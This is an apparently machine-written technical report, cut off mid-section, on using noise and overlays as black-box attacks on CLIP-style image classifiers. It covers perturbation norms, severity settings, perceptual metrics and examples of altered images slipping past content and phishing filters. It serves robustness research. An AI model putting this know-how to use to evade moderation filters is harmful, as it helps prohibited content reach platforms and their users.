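# Common image corruptions as black-box attacks on vision-language classifiers

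## How a contrastive model classifies an image and what counts as a black-box attack

Common image corruptions are simple changes to a picture, such as random speckle, scattered black and white dots, or a faint overlaid pattern. Some arise by accident in cameras and data links, and anyone with an image editor can make them on purpose. After such a change, a picture of a dog can still be plainly a dog to any person while a computer model labels it something else. This report covers contrastive vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, is the best known, and the OpenCLIP models and Google's SigLIP classify images the same way. Corrupting an image requires no knowledge of the model, whereas most research on fooling image classifiers assumes an attacker who can at least query the model and often inspect its internals.

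### From picture to label

CLIP consists of two neural networks: an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder that does the same for a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, without a list of classes. At each step, they took 32,768 image-caption pairs and adjusted both networks to make each image's embedding closer in direction to its own caption's embedding and further from those of the other captions. The method is called contrastive because it contrasts correct pairings with incorrect ones.

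The classes come in afterwards, with no further training, which is why the procedure goes by the name zero-shot classification:

1. Write one sentence per class. The usual template is "a photo of a {class}", which raised CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark by 1.3% over the bare class name.
2. Run each sentence through the text encoder and store the resulting embeddings.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder.
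4. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and each stored one. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles.
5. Choose the class with the highest similarity (the "argmax").

To get probabilities as well, one divides the similarities by a temperature $T$ and passes them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1. Writing $f_x$ for the image's embedding and $t_i$ for the embedding of the sentence for class $i$:

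$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(f_x, t_i)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f_x, t_j)/T)}$$

Radford and colleagues started the temperature $T$ at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the multiplier $1/T$, called the logit scale, at 100. In *ATAC*, a paper on defending CLIP, Su and Balogh (2025) give $T = 0.01$ as the typical setting, which is equivalent to a logit scale of 100.

Suppose there are two classes, dog and wolf, and a picture of a dog has similarity 0.27 with the dog sentence and 0.25 with the wolf sentence. Multiplying by 100 gives scores of 27 and 25. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so the probability of dog is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. If a corruption lowers the dog similarity to 0.24 and doesn't change the wolf similarity, the scores become 24 and 25, the probability of dog falls to $1/(1+e)$, or 27%, and the model labels the picture a wolf.

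The logit scale accounts for much of the drop from 88% to 27%. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the same two pictures would have got 57% and 46%. The label flips at the same point either way, because dividing every similarity by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. The label depends on the gap in similarity between the right class and its nearest rival. If the corruption had lowered both similarities by 0.03, the probability of dog would still be 88%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, any of the 999 wrong classes can overtake the right one.

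The corruption cannot change the sentence embeddings, which are already stored. Radford and colleagues point out that the last stage amounts to an ordinary linear classifier whose weights came from the text encoder. Many users now average the embeddings of several sentences per class, and Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, describe having a language model write the sentences. This changes the stored vectors but not the classification rule. A change to the pixels can therefore alter the answer only by turning the image embedding towards a wrong class's sentence embedding or away from the right one. Only the direction matters, because the cosine ignores a vector's length.

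### What the attacker has to work with

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but definitions otherwise vary. The US standards agency NIST (2025) allows a black-box attacker minimal or no knowledge of the model, and uses "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) uses "black-box" to mean that the attacker can query the model, for example through a paid interface. The term covers attackers in very different positions, from those who can try ten thousand versions of an image before choosing one to those who get a single upload.

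Sorting attackers by the information they use is more useful. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts them this way, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses much the same categories. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, adds attackers who cannot query the model at all.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker does with it | Usual name |
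|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Computes the most damaging change directly | White-box, gradient-based |
| Class scores, by query | Estimates the gradient from how scores move, or searches for changes that lower the right score | Score-based |
| The label only, by query | Starts from a badly altered image that already fools the model and works back towards the original | Decision-based |
| A substitute model | Runs a gradient attack on the substitute and hopes that the result carries over | Transfer-based |
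| None of these | Applies a fixed recipe and sends the result | No settled name |

An untuned corruption belongs in the bottom row. Suya and colleagues call the setting without queries the most challenging one, and the attackers they consider have at least a substitute model. They sort methods into transfer attacks, query attacks and hybrids of the two, and adding noise blindly fits none of these categories. The closest published method is probably one that Brendel and colleagues mention but set aside, which pushes the image in a random direction until the label changes. They describe the resulting changes as highly visible and orders of magnitude larger than those of ordinary attacks. Even this method uses queries to find out when to stop. An attacker with no access has to guess how strong to make the corruption, and a wrong guess either leaves the label unchanged or ruins the image.

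One practical advantage of the weak position is that a single noisy upload creates no pattern of queries for an operator to detect. Attacks that use only the predicted label often require up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, though NIST puts the figure for recent methods at typically under 1,000. An operator can watch for repeated queries in either case.

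Whether an attack is black-box depends on what the attacker uses, even when the model's weights are public. Radford and colleagues published CLIP's weights, so an attacker who correctly guesses that a service runs an unmodified CLIP can compute gradients on their own copy of the model. Testing such a model with corruptions chosen without information about it shows what an uninformed attacker could do, but not the most that a better-informed attacker could do.

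### When a corruption is an attack

An image corruption counts as an attack when somebody chooses it to cause an error while keeping the object recognisable to people. The noise an attacker adds can be identical, pixel for pixel, to noise from a low-quality sensor. If the object didn't have to stay recognisable, the attack would be trivial, since painting the whole image grey defeats any classifier.

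Research on small changes mostly assumes that the image stays recognisable. Suya and colleagues note that the attacks in their survey implicitly assume that the true label stays the same after the change. This assumption is reasonably safe when no pixel changes by more than a few brightness levels. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, drop the size limit and require only that the change preserve the picture's meaning. Without that limit, researchers need to check the assumption, preferably by showing the images to people.

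A blind corruption is also untargeted, because an attacker who gets no feedback has no good way to make the classifier output a particular wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose.

The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks hardly matters for evading a filter. Suppose a platform runs a classifier on every upload and blocks any image classified as "prohibited". The person posting doesn't care which other class the image is assigned, and if the only other class is "acceptable", the targeted and untargeted goals are the same. People must still be able to recognize what the image shows, or there would be no point in posting it.

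In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied pornographic advertisements whose makers had altered them to get past detectors of illicit content. The alterations included noise, transparent boxes and colour changes. The researchers distinguish these images from textbook adversarial examples, which look almost the same as the original, and from pictures too heavily corrupted to be meaningful.

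NIST describes a similar case involving a commercial detector that identifies phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) by how they look. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. These samples used cropping, masking and blurring, and showed no sign of optimisation. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on the same case for its advice that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system".

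Both cases are good evidence of what attackers do in practice, but much weaker evidence of how often it works. The phishing samples include only pages on which the detector had low confidence, so pages it classified as harmless with high confidence are missing from the count. As far as the published accounts show, neither target was a contrastive model. The advertisements predate CLIP by two years, and the phishing detector combined several models of its own.

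### Attacks that use the gradient

The usual yardstick for any of this is an attacker with full access, and two algorithms dominate. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct class and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the model gives the correct class less probability; for CLIP, it can be $-\log p_y$ from the softmax above. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether brightening or darkening that value would raise the loss. FGSM moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no change of at most $\varepsilon$ per value could raise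 it more.

Over any distance the loss does bend, so a direction that was harmful at the start may not remain so. Projected gradient descent, PGD, handles this by taking small steps and computing the gradient afresh after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. In the notation of *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), lightly simplified, the update is

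$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The part in the large brackets is an FGSM step of size $\alpha$ from the current image. The projection $\Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}$ then moves any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image back to the limit. Su and Balogh attack CLIP with ten steps of $\alpha = 1/255$ and a limit of $\varepsilon = 4/255$. On a scale of 0 to 255, every value moves one level per step and ends at most four levels from its original value. They start from a random point inside the limit, which is a common refinement.

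Mądry and colleagues treated PGD as close to the strongest gradient-based attack because of their experiments on small image benchmarks. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They acknowledge that a much worse change could still exist, but the results suggest that an attacker following gradients is unlikely to find it.

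### How large is a change?

The limit $\varepsilon$ is a perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one says how to measure size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual measures, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

- The L0 norm counts how many pixels differ, no matter by how much.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add them up, take the root.
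- The L∞ norm is the single largest change to any value. FGSM and PGD as given above have a budget of this kind.

These can disagree badly, for example when we compare two changes to a mid-grey colour image of 224 by 224 pixels: an FGSM change at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, and salt-and-pepper noise that turns a random 1% of the pixels black or white.

| Norm | FGSM, ε = 4/255 | Salt-and-pepper, 1% of pixels |
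|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50,176 (every pixel) | about 500 |
| L2 | 6.1 | about 19 |
| L∞ | 0.016 | 0.5 |

The noise is a hundred times smaller than the FGSM change under L0, three times larger under L2, and over thirty times larger under L∞. A statement that some corruption "needs a bigger change" than a gradient attack is therefore incomplete without the norm. Carlini and Wagner treat all three norms as reasonable but imperfect approximations of how different two images look to a person, and they do not name a best one.

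### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified clean images that the model misclassifies after the change. It differs from the fall in accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly. Corruption makes it misclassify 20 of those 80, so the attack success rate is 20/80, or 25%. By chance, the model also classifies 4 of the other 20 images correctly once they are corrupted, so its accuracy is now 64%. The drop in accuracy is 16 percentage points, or 20% of the starting value, and both figures differ from the attack success rate.

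Some test sets have no clean originals, so Zimmerli and colleagues had to estimate the success rate from the relative fall in accuracy (the 20% in the example), taking clean accuracy from a similar set of images. They checked this method on 36 models and 19 attacks for which they had both the clean and the attacked version of every image. The estimates were too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, but the ranking of the models stayed consistent, so the estimates are good enough for comparing models.

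The error can be larger elsewhere. Let $a$ be clean accuracy and $r$ the share of initially misclassified images that the corruption corrects. The relative fall in accuracy then understates the attack success rate by $r(1-a)/a$, which grows quickly as clean accuracy drops. If $r$ is 5%, the understatement is about 1.6 percentage points for a model with the 76.2% accuracy that Radford and colleagues report for their best CLIP on ImageNet. With the same $r$, it would be about 20 points on a benchmark of aircraft types, where Su and Balogh measured a clean accuracy of 20.1% for a smaller CLIP.

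## How noise and overlays are made and how their strength is set

Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and overlays are simple to make, and each has one main setting: the standard deviation σ of the noise, the share p of pixels that turn black or white, or the opacity α of the overlay. The effect of a given setting depends on the scale of the pixel values, the size of the image and the stage at which the corruption is applied.

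Many CLIP models take images of 224 by 224 pixels as input. Each of the 50,176 pixels in a colour image of this size has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 150,528 numbers. Each value runs from 0 to 1, and a pixel is black when all three are 0 and white when all three are 1.

### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every value $x_i$ in the list:

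$$x'_i = \operatorname{clip}(x_i + n_i,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad n_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Each of a pixel's three colour values gets its own random draw, so the grain is coloured. The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because an ordinary image file can't hold values outside that range. After clipping, *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on a noise-resistant network design, rounds each value down to one of the 256 levels of an image file, then normalises it by subtracting the average of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation.

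The order of these steps matters because CLIP's normalisation divides by roughly 0.27, so noise of σ = 0.1 added after that step is equivalent to only about σ = 0.027 on the original pixels. The image library scikit-image sets noise strength by the variance, σ², and its default of 0.01 gives σ = 0.1, according to a copy of the source code hosted by Farmonaut. Entering 0.1 in the belief that it is σ therefore produces noise of about σ = 0.32.

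Clipping weakens strong noise and makes it reduce contrast, because white pixels can only get darker and black pixels can only get lighter. This happens even when the noise averages zero before clipping. At σ = 0.112, black areas lighten by about 11 of the 256 levels on average.

When noisy pixel values are clipped to the valid range, raising an already high σ adds little to the typical change in pixel value. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) tests values up to σ = 3 on the 0-to-1 scale, with clipping. On a mid-grey image, σ = 1 would turn 62% of the values fully black or white, and σ = 3 would turn 87%. The root-mean-square change would rise only from 0.43 to 0.48, because no value can move further than 0.5 from mid-grey. The paper describes σ = 1 as producing "clearly visible grain", which is a mild description of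 such an image, so the scale is worth checking before comparing its σ values with those in other papers. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula without a clipping step.

### Salt-and-pepper noise

Salt-and-pepper noise leaves most values alone and replaces the rest with an extreme:

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

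The index $i$ can stand for a whole pixel or for a single colour value, and the results look different. The *SaltAndPepper* transform in Albumentations, a widely used Python library, draws one mask for all three channels, so every affected pixel turns pure black or pure white. The scikit-image function makes a separate random draw for each colour value. Most affected pixels then have only one of their three colour values replaced, which leaves red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow specks on a grey image.

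The per-channel version also changes more pixels. A pixel stays unchanged only if all three of its values do, so the share of affected pixels is $1-(1-p)^3$. At $p = 5\%$, that is 14% of the pixels, nearly three times as many as in the per-pixel version.

ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of corrupted images, uses the per-channel version of salt-and-pepper noise under the name impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who built the benchmark, call it "a color analogue of salt-and-pepper noise" in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019).

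Salt-and-pepper noise need not have equal amounts of white and black dots. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues give salt and pepper separate probabilities in their formula but set them equal. Albumentations by default draws the share of white dots at random between 40% and 60%. Using only white dots would also brighten the picture.

### Overlays

An overlay blends a second image, the texture $t$, into the first:

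$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, t$$

The picture is unchanged at α = 0, and only the texture remains at α = 1. Applying the formula only inside the shapes of a mask covers part of the picture. The result needs no clipping, because a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1.

Subtracting $x$ from both sides gives the change, $\alpha(t - x)$, so the strength depends on both the opacity $\alpha$ and the difference between the overlay $t$ and the image $x$. For example, a white grid at $\alpha = 0.3$ barely shows on snow but stands out on a dark coat.

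Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Through the Mask*, built overlays of this sort to resemble those of hCaptcha, a service that tells people from bots by asking them to recognise pictures. They used circles, diamonds, squares and a "knit" of overlapping diamonds. Each overlay has an opacity and a density, which is set from 0 to 100 and controls how many shapes fill each row and column. They tested a grid of settings on a CLIP model, with 5 to 20 images per combination, and chose a density of 70 and opacities of 50 to 170 out of 255, or roughly 20% to 67%. Reusing these settings takes no queries, but they were chosen using feedback from a model of the kind under attack.

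ImageNet-C also has overlays, though it classes them as weather. In YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, fog adds $c$ times a random cloud texture to the picture and rescales the result. For a picture whose brightest value is 1, this is exactly the formula above with $\alpha = c/(1+c)$. Over the benchmark's five strengths, $c$ rises from 1.5 to 3, so $\alpha$ rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The third and fourth strengths have the same opacity and differ only in the roughness of the clouds.

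Frost blends a photograph of ice crystals into the image, using weights that add up to more than one. The image and the ice are weighted 1 and 0.4 at the mildest strength, and 0.6 and 0.75 at the harshest. The blend therefore brightens the image and needs clipping.

### Before or after resizing

A classification service usually shrinks an upload to the model's input size. Shrinking with a proper filter averages neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels independent noise. If the image shrinks by a factor $s$ in each direction, each new pixel averages about $s^2$ old ones, so the variance of the noise falls from $\sigma^2$ to about $\sigma^2/s^2$ and its standard deviation from $\sigma$ to about $\sigma/s$.

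Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, prove that noise energy per output pixel falls at this rate for a class of smoothing filters. In their example, shrinking an image from 384 to 224 pixels leaves about 34% of the noise energy, or 58% of the standard deviation.

Shrinking a photo 500 pixels square to a model's 224-pixel input reduces noise of σ = 0.25 to about 0.11. *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data* (2026) adds noise of 3% and 8% of the brightness range before shrinking its images. Shrinking by a factor of four would reduce the 8% noise to 2% of the brightness range.

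Fine-grained noise nearly stops working on a large photo. If the photo is 3,000 pixels square, $s$ is about 13. Even noise of σ = 1, which would turn most of a mid-grey area black or white, then leaves a grain of only about 0.03 after shrinking. The main remaining effect is lost contrast, because clipping reduces the differences between tones near mid-grey to about 38% of their original size. For grain to reach the model, an attacker has to shrink the photo before adding the noise, or make the grain coarser.

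Shrinking an image makes salt-and-pepper noise look less like salt and pepper and more like mild Gaussian noise. When a mid-grey image shrinks by a factor of two, a lone white dot becomes a slightly light pixel, 0.125 above its surroundings instead of 0.5. At p = 5%, dots affect about 19% of the pixels in the smaller image.

Averaging neighbouring pixels leaves an overlay of large shapes almost intact, because the overlay changes those pixels in the same direction and the changes don't cancel out. Jabary and colleagues applied their masks both to full-size images and to images already shrunk to 128 pixels square. At equal opacity, the masks generally reduced the models' accuracy more on the small images, though the two test sets also contained different pictures.

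How much resizing reduces noise depends on the filter. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels without averaging, so the noise keeps its full σ. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) used this method to bring every image to 256 pixels on its shorter side before applying a low-resolution corruption. Otherwise, the same corruption setting would have degraded large images less than small ones.

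When the model's input is larger than the image, resizing enlarges the noise too. Going from 32 to 224 pixels stretches each grain over a patch about seven pixels wide, which later averaging can't easily remove. YAMLE's copy of the benchmark code uses weaker noise for small images, with a maximum σ of 0.10 at 32 pixels and 0.18 at 64, compared with 0.38 for ordinary images.

### Three corruptions of equal size

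Once the image has its final size, one could try to make corruptions comparable by giving them the same norm. Take a mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels and three changes to it:

- Gaussian noise with σ = 0.112. The expected squared change per value is σ², or 0.0125.
- Salt-and-pepper noise with p = 5%. Each affected value moves by 0.5, so the expected squared change is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125.
- An overlay at opacity 0.5 on half the pixels, with a texture whose mean squared difference from the image is 0.1. The average squared change is 0.5 × 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.0125.

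Multiplying by 150,528 values and taking the root gives an L2 size of about 43.4 in each case. The other two norms, the largest change to any value (L∞) and the number of changed pixels (L0), come out very differently:

| Corruption | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 43.4 | about 0.5 | about 50,000 pixels |
| Salt-and-pepper, per pixel | 43.4 | 0.5 | about 2,500 pixels |
| Salt-and-pepper, per channel | 43.4 | 0.5 | about 7,200 pixels |
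| Overlay on half the pixels | 43.4 | 0.16 to 0.25 | about 25,000 pixels |

The overlay changes the image least under L∞, and per-pixel salt-and-pepper noise changes it least by far under L0. The overlay's L∞ is 0.16 if every covered value differs from the texture by the same amount, and up to 0.25 if some differ by the maximum possible on a grey image. The L∞ of Gaussian noise comes from the most extreme few of 150,528 draws, which are about four and a half standard deviations from the mean.

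The norms also don't depend on where the changes are in the image. Shuffling the overlay's changes to random positions on the grey image would turn the circles or squares into scattered specks with exactly the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms. A person would see two different pictures, and a network that detects edges and shapes need not respond to them in the same way.

### Preset severity levels

ImageNet-C uses fixed recipes to set the strength of each corruption, so no norm has to be chosen. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severity levels, for 75 corrupted versions. Four more types, including speckle noise and mud spatter, are for tuning, so that researchers don't tune on the test itself. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every version also has slight compression damage.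 The project's instructions, copied at Ecosyste.ms, recommend using these files instead of computing noise on the fly, so that everyone tests on identical pixels.

These are the settings for the two noise types most relevant to a blind attacker, with the L2 size that each would have on the mid-grey image after clipping:

| Severity level | Gaussian σ | Impulse p | L2, Gaussian | L2, impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
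| 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 31 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 47 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 69 | 58 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 96 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 123 | 101 |

The two types of noise are similar in strength at the first two levels and diverge after that. The comparison is different again on real photographs, which have dark and bright pixels as well as mid-grey ones. Replacing a dark or bright pixel with black or white changes it more, on average, than replacing a mid-grey one, while clipping removes more of the Gaussian noise from dark and bright pixels.

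A preset level fixes a corruption's settings, so results on that corruption can be compared across papers, but levels are a poor guide for comparing different corruptions. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used standard image-quality metrics to measure the levels of several corruption collections in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. Steps between levels were uneven even within one collection, and for some corruptions the measured damage did not rise steadily with the level. Two collections had a corruption called "Gaussian blur", but their level 3 versions did not match.

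Labels such as "mild" also don't correspond to a fixed noise strength. For 32-pixel images, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues called σ = 0.1 mild, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 strong. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, their mild noise equals level 5, the highest severity, in the benchmark code's settings for images of that size.

*SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of editing a model's internal image representations, left out level 5, the top of the scale, when corrupting images for CLIP because the object was often obscured. An error on such an image may not count as a successful attack. *ConwayNet* goes well beyond level 5, up to σ = 1.2 and p = 0.9. This range is useful for finding where a model collapses, but p = 0.9 leaves only one value in ten intact.

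### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are simply harder than others, and averaging raw error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

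The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error can hide large differences in actual error rates. ResNet-50, a later standard network, misclassifies about 71% of images with Gaussian noise and 47% of images with JPEG compression. Its corruption errors on the two are nonetheless similar, at 80% and 77%, because AlexNet's average error is 88.6% on the noise and 60.7% on the compression. Multiplying a corruption error by AlexNet's average error recovers the actual error rate, which is what matters to an attacker.

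A good mCE can also come from being accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a second measure, the relative mCE, which subtracts the error on clean images before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's, but a relative mCE of 105%. It makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it makes fewer mistakes on all images, and its accuracy drops slightly more than AlexNet's when images are corrupted.

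Both scores average over corruption types and strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as an average-case measure, in contrast to adversarial robustness, which is worst-case. An attacker falls somewhere between the two, because they have no gradient to follow but can skip brightness changes and use only noise. Accuracy on one corruption at one severity is more informative about such an attacker than an mCE.

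### A norm budget

Work on gradient-based perturbations instead fixes the largest allowed norm. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses two typical budgets, 4/255 in the L∞ norm and 3 in the L2 norm. Such budgets make attacks comparable when they can change the image in any way within the limit, but they are poorly suited to corruptions.

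An L∞ budget of 4/255 practically rules out salt-and-pepper noise, since a single dot on mid-grey exceeds it by a factor of 32. Gaussian noise must be weak enough that its most extreme draw stays within the budget. For a 224-pixel image, this means a σ of about 0.0034, which is less than one brightness level. An overlay with α = 4/255 stays within the budget whatever its texture.

The L2 budget of 3 allows Gaussian noise of σ = 0.0077, about two brightness levels, or black and white dots on 12 pixels of the mid-grey image. The corruptions in the equal-norm example have norms more than 14 times that budget. So a study that finds random noise harmless within such a budget has tested noise far weaker than anything in ImageNet-C.

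Readers also need the image size to interpret an L2 budget. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.112 has an L2 norm of 43.4 at 224 pixels and 65 at 336 pixels, though the noise per pixel is equally strong at both sizes.

### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Perceptual measures try to hold visible damage fixed. The simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels. With values from 0 to 1 and MSE as the mean squared change,

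$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original. PSNR is only the L2 norm on another scale, although it is grouped with the perceptual measures. All the corruptions in the equal-norm example have an MSE of 0.0125, which gives a PSNR of 19.0 decibels.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images. For a window with means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

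$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over its windows, and it equals 1 when the two images are identical.

Noise scores poorly on SSIM because it lowers the score sharply in smooth areas, which have little to do with recognising objects. A flat patch of sky has no structure for the noisy version to match, so with the usual $c_2 = 0.0009$, noise of σ = 0.112 lowers the score there to about 0.07. In a strongly textured patch with a variance of 0.05, the same noise leaves the score at 0.89. The SSIM of a noisy photo therefore depends heavily on how much smooth background it has.

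*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth, aimed for an SSIM of 0.7 with blur, colour, weather and quality corruptions. For noise, it lowered the target to 0.2 to reach what it judged to be comparable strength. Participants then saw a clean frame next to three strengths of one corruption, and over 140 comparisons their choices agreed with the intended strength 87% of the time. Each comparison used only one type of corruption, so the study supports the individual settings better than it supports the claim that noise at 0.2 is as strong as fog at 0.7.

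LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a trained network and measures how far apart their internal features are. Its weights come from human judgments in which people saw a reference patch and two distorted versions, and picked the version more similar to the reference. LPIPS is a distance, so a lower value means the images are more similar.

*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) compared image-similarity measures by eye on ImageNet-C. LPIPS was not sensitive enough to fog and contrast changes, even though fog was obvious at the lowest level. Multi-scale SSIM was more sensitive than the other measures to zooms and shifts. Setting the strengths of different corruptions to give equal LPIPS scores would therefore allow too much fog, while doing the same with multi-scale SSIM would allow too little zoom.

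CLIP can serve as a perceptual measure, using the cosine similarity between its embeddings of the clean and corrupted images. Croce and colleagues found that one OpenCLIP model agreed with human choices on 85.1% of comparisons in a standard test, but on 0.0% after an L∞ attack with a budget of 4/255. The measure is also circular for studying attacks on CLIP, because a corruption fools the model by moving the embedding, so it would count as a large change even if people hardly noticed it.

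Researchers can combine measures to keep several properties steady. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) added six simulated sensor faults to the usual corruptions and set their strengths before running any model. On 500 images per dataset, level 1 had to have a PSNR near 25, and level 5 a PSNR near 12 to 14 and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40. At level 5, the new faults were still often harsher than the older corruptions, and the paper warns against treating equal levels as equally difficult.

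Jabary and colleagues went further and merged four measures into one quality score, a weighted average:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15% |
| PSNR | 25% |
| SSIM | 35% |
| LPIPS | 25% |

The weights in the quality score were chosen to balance the importance of its components, not fitted to human judgements. The conversions matter as much as the weights, because PSNR is in decibels and LPIPS, unlike the other components, is lower for better images. Circles scored 0.45 at an opacity of 50 out of 255 and 0.07 at 170, while the knit pattern scored 0.54 and 0.18 at the same opacities. These scores are fine for ranking masks within the study but have no meaning outside it. A score of 0.45, for example, doesn't mean that 45% of people would recognise the object.

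The study also adds this quality score to the number of places the correct class falls in the model's ranking. For circles at the highest opacity, the sum is 310.88, of which quality contributes 0.07. The sum therefore in effect measures the drop in rank, and it favours the most opaque masks.

### Recognition by people

The direct way to hold recognisability fixed is to ask volunteers to name the object in corrupted images, then use the highest corruption strength at which they still get, say, 95% right.

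None of the measures above can replace this test. Becker and colleagues stress that their measures describe distortion and do not predict how hard a task becomes. Fine noise over a whole photo can greatly lower its PSNR and still leave a dog easy to recognize, while a small patch over the one marking that separates two bird species barely changes any metric.

Recognition tests also have weaknesses. People do better when choosing among 10 classes than among 1,000, and better with unlimited time than with a quick glance. A test with an average accuracy of 95% can still include images that nobody recognises, and those may be the ones the model gets wrong, so researchers need to compare human and model answers image by image.

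Many studies don't test their images on volunteers. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues set their Gaussian levels through preliminary experiments, by "comparable perceived degradation". Jabary and colleagues leave a detailed human evaluation of their masks to future work, so the claim that people can solve the masked images is based on how those images look to the researchers.

### The smallest strength that flips each image

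Another method is to raise σ, p or α for each image until the label changes, and record the value at which it does. For each corruption, the median of these values over many images is the strength that fools the model half the time, which avoids the need to choose arbitrary levels.

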